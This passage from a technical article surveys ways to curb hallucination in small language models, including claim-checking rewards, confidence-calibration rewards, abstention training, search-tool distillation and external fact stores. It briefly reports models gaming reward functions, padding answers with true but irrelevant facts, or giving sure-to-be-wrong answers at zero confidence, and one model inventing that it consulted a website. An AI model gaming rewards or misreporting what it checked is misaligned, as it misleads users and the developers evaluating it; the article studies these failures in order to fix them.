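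They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do better. For each answer, a program extracts the claims that can be checked, searches Google for evidence and has a 70-billion-parameter model judge each one. Running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning. If *F* of the *T* claims have support, a correctly formatted answer earns

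$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

*W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The "+1" in the first term keeps a single true claim from scoring as well as fifty. One supported claim out of one earns 0.5, nine out of nine earn 0.9, and an answer with no claims earns 0. The second term adds a further reward for detail.

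The first term also determines when another claim is worth adding. If the claim has a chance *p* of being supported, it raises the expected value of this term only if

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

After nine supported claims, a tenth is worth adding only if its chance of being supported is above 90%. If the model has made no claims yet, any chance above zero is enough. The reward therefore trains a model to be selective once it has made supported claims, but not to decline when it lacks information about the subject.

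A model can also raise its score with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes responded that few details of his work were available, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this. The table shows averages over the six sets. GPT-4o judged how often the answer was better than the original model's.

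| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weighted ten times as much | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

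Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and a larger number of supported ones, so it didn't improve by saying less. It can't have learned many new facts from about 7,000 training prompts, so it presumably got better at choosing claims it had good grounds for.

The program checks only the final answer, so the reasoning trace may still contain fabricated claims. No people checked the claims, and similar automatic checkers produced both the reward and the test results. Chen and colleagues report no mathematics scores, so it is unknown whether the training weakened the model's reasoning.

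### Rewards for honest confidence

A refusal hides how close the model came to answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model give an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

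$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the last form, only (*q* − *p*)² depends on the stated confidence *q*. It is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. That reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A student with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.0025 if it states 5%, but −0.81 if it states 95%.

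Some scoring rules can encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, a model that is unlikely to be right can score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. In a small prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty did this almost every time.

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. One copy received the confidence reward, and the other received the ordinary reward for right answers only. Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same (62.1% with the confidence reward and 63.0% without), but the confidence reward led to a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward.

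In a second experiment, on mathematics, the confidence reward barely changed accuracy, which was 72.7% with it and 72.9% without. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, which could already write reasoning traces. Averaged over six tests outside the training subject, the model's calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.29 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was the same.

One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model with ordinary training answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the confidence reward answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote that this was not a well-known name in the field, which is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. But its explanation for the doubt included a second fabrication, that the society's website gave no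 information about the winner, although the model had no way to visit the website.

### New subjects

A developer can't train a student on every subject its users will ask about. Zhang and colleagues tested whether R-Tuning carries over to new subjects by training on half of the subjects in a dataset and testing on the rest. They measured average precision, which is higher when the model gets more answers right and when it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The table shows scores on the new subjects after ordinary fine-tuning and after R-Tuning. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions.

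| Model | ParaRel | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 68.4 → 69.4 | 26.1 → 24.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 78.1 → 74.6 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 64.1 → 77.3 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

Only the largest model clearly benefited. The smallest scored close to chance on MMLU, so it had little knowledge to distinguish from guesses. Training on five datasets at once carried over to a sixth, which suggests that varied training data helps.

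The trained models also refused at least 87% of questions that contradict common sense or involve invented concepts, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But such questions, like those Song and colleagues used, are easy to recognise as odd.

This table gives more detailed results for the confidence reward. The first number in each pair is for ordinary reinforcement learning and the second is for the confidence reward, both after training on HotpotQA. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. CommonsenseQA is an easy multiple-choice test.

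| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 | 50% → 73% |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 | 50% → 60% |
| GPQA | 39.5% → 41.5% | 0.60 → 0.16 | 50% → 55% |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% → 91.3% | 0.09 → 0.30 | 50% → 73% |

(A small Llama model graded the SimpleQA answers, perhaps leniently. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.5% here but 5.3% in the runs by Yao and colleagues.)

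On TriviaQA, the model learned to distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones, though it had not trained on trivia. On SimpleQA it did only slightly better than chance at this, even though its calibration error fell by more than half. Most of that improvement must come from lower confidence in all its answers. Lower confidence hurt on CommonsenseQA, where the model was right nine times out of ten but its confidence was too low.

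This matches Skywork's nearly random refusals on Chinese SimpleQA. When a small model has stored very few of the facts in a subject, training can make it more doubtful about the whole subject, but is much less effective at teaching it which few of its answers are right. A developer who wants the model to refuse when its stated confidence is low would therefore have to set the cut-off separately for each subject, using questions with known answers.

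## Giving a small reasoner facts from outside its weights

Doubt about a whole subject is more useful in a model that can search, because searching unnecessarily only takes extra time, while refusing unnecessarily loses a right answer. If a small reasoner can look up all its SimpleQA answers, it doesn't have to work out which few are right.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would build the whole model around this idea. In a tweet quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes this "cognitive core" as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that current models memorize too well, which probably distracts them from general patterns, and that he wants them to have less memory "so that they have to look things up". Sean Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well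 as large ones?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also named such a model as a goal.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a user asks when the lighthouse at Port Ellery switched to electric light. The model never stored the date, but a local history in its search index gives it as 1931. The model has to do four things to get there:

1. Notice that it lacks the date, and search before it writes "1924".
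2. Write a query that will find the local history.
3. Pick the right passage from the results, which may also include the opening of the town's power station in 1921.
4. Answer 1931, even if something in its weights or its own trace points to another year.

A model with little knowledge can fail at any of these steps. It must recognize that it lacks a fact before it can either search for it or abstain, so a developer can train both behaviors together. For example, when *IDK v1*, an experimental version of Qwen3.5-4B, doesn't know an answer, it searches if it has a search tool and otherwise declines to answer.

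The query is easy to write here because the question names the lighthouse. Writing a query is harder when the user describes something without naming it. In one medical exam question, a woman has lost weight without trying and always feels warmer than her boyfriend. A doctor would suspect Graves' disease, an overactive thyroid, and look up its treatment. A model that has never learned about the disease can only search for the symptoms. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about acronyms and consider stored knowledge necessary for using tools well.

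Choosing a passage also takes some background knowledge. For example, a report that "the harbour lights" went electric in 1921 might refer to the lighthouse or to the lamps on the quay.

In the last step, a small model has the advantage of storing fewer facts that could contradict the passage. But a reasoning model may have already made up a fact that does. If its trace includes an invented grant from 1923, it has to abandon its own conclusion when it reads the passage.

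### Distilling the search along with the reasoning

*Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to teach small models to reason with retrieved text. ChatGPT wrote out the reasoning for questions from the US medical licensing exam. Student models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters then learned to reproduce that reasoning when given the question and a relevant Wikipedia passage.

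In training, the researchers used ChatGPT's finished reasoning as the search query, which found passages on the right disease. That reasoning isn't available when the student model answers a new question, and the question itself is often a poor query. So they trained a second small model, called a reranker, to predict how highly each of 100 search results would have scored if ChatGPT's reasoning had been the query. The table shows accuracy on the four-option exam questions.

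| Student | No passage | Keyword search | Search with reranker | Passage found with ChatGPT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 31.0% | 33.1% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| 780 million | 39.6% | 41.9% | 44.6% | 49.8% |
| 3 billion | 46.3% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 53.5% |

Without a passage, the largest student recognised Graves' disease in the woman's case, but it falsely stated that glucocorticoids are the first-line treatment and chose them. This single invented premise led an otherwise sound argument to the wrong answer. Retrieving a passage on the subject prevented the error, and the student correctly chose methimazole.

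The smallest student gained 7 points from search with the reranker, and the largest gained less than 3. The two larger students score about 5 points higher still in the last column, which is roughly what they lost by not knowing what to search for. Better search would still leave many errors. Kang, Lee and colleagues examined 30 questions that ChatGPT got right and the largest student got wrong. The search had missed the relevant passage in 15 of them, and in the other 15 the student had the passage but reasoned to a wrong answer.

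A student can also search in the middle of its reasoning, once it has worked out what it needs. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to do this. Their teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, writes a thought, then a short program that searches Wikipedia or does a calculation, then reads the result and continues. The students learned from its successful traces on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. The loss is

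$$L = -\sum_t \ln q(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

where *x* is the question, *rₜ* is the thought at step *t*, *aₜ* is the program, and *τ* with the subscript "< *t*" is everything before that step, including earlier search results. The search results count as context, but the student is not trained to produce them. In ordinary distillation, a student learns to write dates it never stored, which teaches it to guess. Here it learns to write a search, and when a later thought repeats the date, the student can copy it from the result.

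The next table shows average scores, calculated from the paper's results, on four tests that require combining two or three facts. The students in the middle column received passages once, at the start.

| Model | Reasoning from memory | Passages supplied once | Searching while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.2% | 17.5% | 22.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 16.5% | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 3 billion | 23.2% | 26.4% | 34.1% |
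| 7 billion | 27.9% | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| Teacher, 32 billion | 35.8% | | 47.5% |

The 3-billion-parameter student with search scored close to its teacher answering from memory. Supplying passages only once helped much less, and on MuSiQue it lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 9.0% to 6.6%. A search based on the question typically finds the first fact but not the ones that depend on it. Searching during reasoning raised the score to 19.6%.

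These gains depended on training as well as access to the tools. When the researchers only described the tools in a prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 7.8%, about half its score without tools, partly because many of its programs didn't run.

Search also did little to close the gap between small and large models. The 3-billion-parameter student was about 13 points behind its teacher with or without search. Larger students searched more often, while smaller ones tended to settle for the first document they found, even if it lacked the answer. In one variant, the teacher began each trace as it would a normal worked solution. This helped with hard mathematics, but the students searched less, and the smallest student's MuSiQue score fell from 7.0% to 3.4%. Kang, Jeong and colleagues suggest that such openings encourage a model to state facts from memory.

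### A test whose answers are in the store

The open-source project OpenBallast separates reading a fact from finding it. It offers a file of facts that a user can pair with any small model. According to its data card, *ballast t0*, the file holds 197 million statements from Wikidata about 25 million people, places and things, and takes up 1.5 GB. The project tested Google's Gemma 4 models on about 50,000 questions in 2026.

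| Gemma 4 model | Right, alone | Right, with the store | Hallucination, alone | Hallucination, with the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 60.8% | 86.8% | 24.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 billion | 66.2% | 91.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% |
| 12 billion | 68.3% | 91.0% | 20.7% | 4.9% |

OpenBallast concludes that models of different sizes differ mostly in how much they have memorized. The tie between the two larger models supports this. The smallest model's results fit this conclusion less well, because it makes almost 50% more errors than the largest with the store (13.2% against 9.0%), but only about 25% more without it.

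The test is also much easier than a real lookup. A sample question in *ballast evalsets* asks for George Rankin's occupation and comes with his Wikidata identifier, the right answer (politician) and seven wrong ones, including guitarist and film producer. The project compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. OpenBallast reports results with "a real, non-generative lookup" separately, so for the main scores each model is probably given the right person's entry without a search. If so, those scores show that a small model can read a fact it has been given, but not that it would notice it lacked the fact, write a good query or pick the right entry. A real lookup also seems to increase the amount of stored data needed. According to the data card, the smallest model needs 180 MB to beat the largest one working alone, but 470 MB with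 a real lookup.

The project's harder test uses passages from the whole of English Wikipedia, and the model has to find the passage and write the answer itself. On 2,000 questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 15.4% to 33.2%, according to *ballast t1*, but the model still failed on about two-thirds of the questions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but this one is closer to what a user would experience.

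The store reduced false answers to questions it could answer, but it also increased them on questions that had no answer. A model with a page of facts about a lighthouse may be more likely to give a date even if the page doesn't contain one. Developers therefore still need to train such a model to abstain.

OpenBallast estimates that storing a fact in weights takes about 100 times as many bytes as storing it in the file. That estimate compares the file with the 19 GB of extra weights in a larger model, which also hold skills and language. Lu and colleagues' estimate of 67 parameters per Wikidata fact allows a more direct comparison. At that rate, 197 million statements would need 13 billion parameters, or 26 GB at 16 bits each, about 18 times the size of the file. The searchable version of the file takes up 9.2 GB, so the weights would be only about three times as large. But the file can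 be stored on disk, which is far cheaper than the fast memory that weights need.

### When memory and evidence disagree

A developer can try to keep facts out of the weights from the start, so that the model has little stored knowledge that could conflict with a passage it is given. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models* (2025) describes a method that marks facts in the training text as database lookups and leaves the returned values out of the loss. This trains the model to request a fact without training it to memorize the value.

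In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with numbered labels before training, leaving numbers and dates in. Each label stays the same throughout a document but changes between documents. The model can still learn how biographies work and what a mayor does, but not who was mayor of which town. When a user asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the evidence with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

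The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters that differed only in this replacement. Without any evidence, the largest ordinary model answered 40.3% of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, and its counterpart answered 3.8%. The next table shows the results for 1.7-billion-parameter models that could search Wikipedia but didn't have to.

| Test | Training text | Right | Searched | Unsupported answers |
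|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 38.2% | 41% | 21.5% |
| | Names replaced | 44.9% | 56% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 55.8% | 38% | 18.7% |
| | Names replaced | 61.7% | 49% | 11.4% |

The model without names searched more, gave fewer unsupported answers and got more questions right. Its TriviaQA accuracy is puzzling. It searched on only 49% of the questions, so it must have answered at least 12% correctly without searching, yet models trained this way recalled almost nothing in the tests without evidence. The accuracy may cover only the questions each model attempted, which would favour the one that abstains more. The models trained on 10 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what developers now use. With that much more data, an ordinary model might read evidence so well that replacing names would add little.

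Knowing about a subject can also help a model read about it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten versions of each text that had invented names, numbers and dates but required the same reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine tested models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions.

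Only 1–3% of the models' wrong answers were the real-world ones. That share would have been much higher if the models had been ignoring the text and answering from memory, so familiar names probably make a text easier to follow in some other way.

When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers in a text, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered as the text became entirely invented. This is evidence that memory interferes, because a half-changed text about Apollo contradicts facts that the model has stored, while a fully invented one has much less to contradict. More thinking didn't remove the disadvantage of invented texts. On these, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.1 points lower at low effort and 4.4 points lower at both medium and high.

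The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cohen and colleagues trained their models only on text with labels in place of most names, so labels were normal input. An ordinary small model is trained on text with real names, then has to read about people and places that rarely appeared in its training. Tighidet and colleagues' results suggest it would read such passages somewhat less accurately than passages on familiar subjects, but still well enough for search to be worthwhile. Even on invented texts, gpt-oss-20b answered 88% of all the questions correctly.

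### Memory inside the model

A model can also read from a separate memory of its own without writing a query. For example, a memory layer is a large table of learned entries added to an ordinary model. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers, finds the few entries that match it best and adds their contents to its calculation. The table can be very large without slowing the model much, because the model reads only those few entries. But the model still learns the entries from training text, so a rare fact would need to appear repeatedly in that text.

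Apple's 2025 hierarchical memories method uses a small model for common knowledge and reasoning, and adds a block of memory parameters chosen to suit the prompt. In one test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time about the chemical elements that appear least often in its training text. Adding 140 million memory parameters, 10% of the model's size, raised this to 83%. These evidently helped much more with rare facts than the same number of ordinary parameters would have.

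DeepSeek's Engram (2026) converts the last few tokens, such as "Port Ellery lighthouse", directly into a row number in a table, so the model doesn't have to compare entries to choose one. According to *Why force models to compute knowledge*, the motivation is that an ordinary model runs its entire network even to retrieve the capital of France. An individual developer has built small tables like this that attach to a finished model. In *Engram cartridges*, one table lets a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model recall 97.9% of the 380 results from a season of English football. The model's own weights don't change, so adding these facts can't overwrite old ones.

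*KBLAM* converts each fact into a pair of numerical vectors that the model can read directly while generating text. The method fits more than 10,000 facts into an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. That could cover a company's product catalogue but is a tiny fraction of Wikidata.

With all of these designs, a small model doesn't have to write a query, and with most of them it doesn't have to decide whether to search. But if a fact is missing from both the memory and the model's weights, the model still has to detect that none of the entries it has read answers the question.

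### How much knowledge search needs

Supporters of a cognitive core can point to a theoretical result by Kang, Lee and colleagues. They consider a model that has to complete documents made of random bits. Without a store, the model must memorize practically everything in them. With a store of *M* documents, the amount it has to memorize per document is on the order of

$$\log_2 \frac{M^2}{2\varepsilon}$$

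bits, where *ε* is the extra error allowed. For a million documents and an extra error of 1%, this is about 46 bits, however long the documents are. The model needs only enough information to find the right document. Cohen and colleagues' results add some practical support, since their models lost nearly all their facts about named things and still did better on common-sense questions when they had the necessary context.

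Goedecke doubts that reasoning and facts separate so cleanly. People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalize it only after much practice, so removing the examples from a model might also remove the technique. He also cites research at Anthropic in which larger models had more abstract concepts, such as "animal" where a small model had only "dog". In a 2024 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy himself wrote that thinking and knowledge are "entangled" in training text. He concluded that models must first get larger so that they can help rewrite the text into a form smaller models can learn from.

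The experiments with search give the doubters some support. Small student models stayed well behind their teacher even when both could search, and student models did better on medical questions when ChatGPT's reasoning supplied the query. But larger models also reason better, so we can't tell how much of these gaps is due to knowledge. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one small model, teach one the vocabulary of a field, and compare how often each finds the right passage.

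Much of the disagreement may be about different kinds of knowledge. To look up the Port Ellery date, a model needs to know what a lighthouse is, which any small model has learned from countless documents, but it doesn't need to know any dates. To look up the treatment for the woman in the exam question, it needs to know the medical fact that links her symptoms to Graves' disease. In specialist fields, many of these linking facts are rare in ordinary training text, so a small model may not have stored them.

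A developer could teach the model a limited set of facts chosen in advance, which takes little training, and leave doses, dates and prices in an external store.
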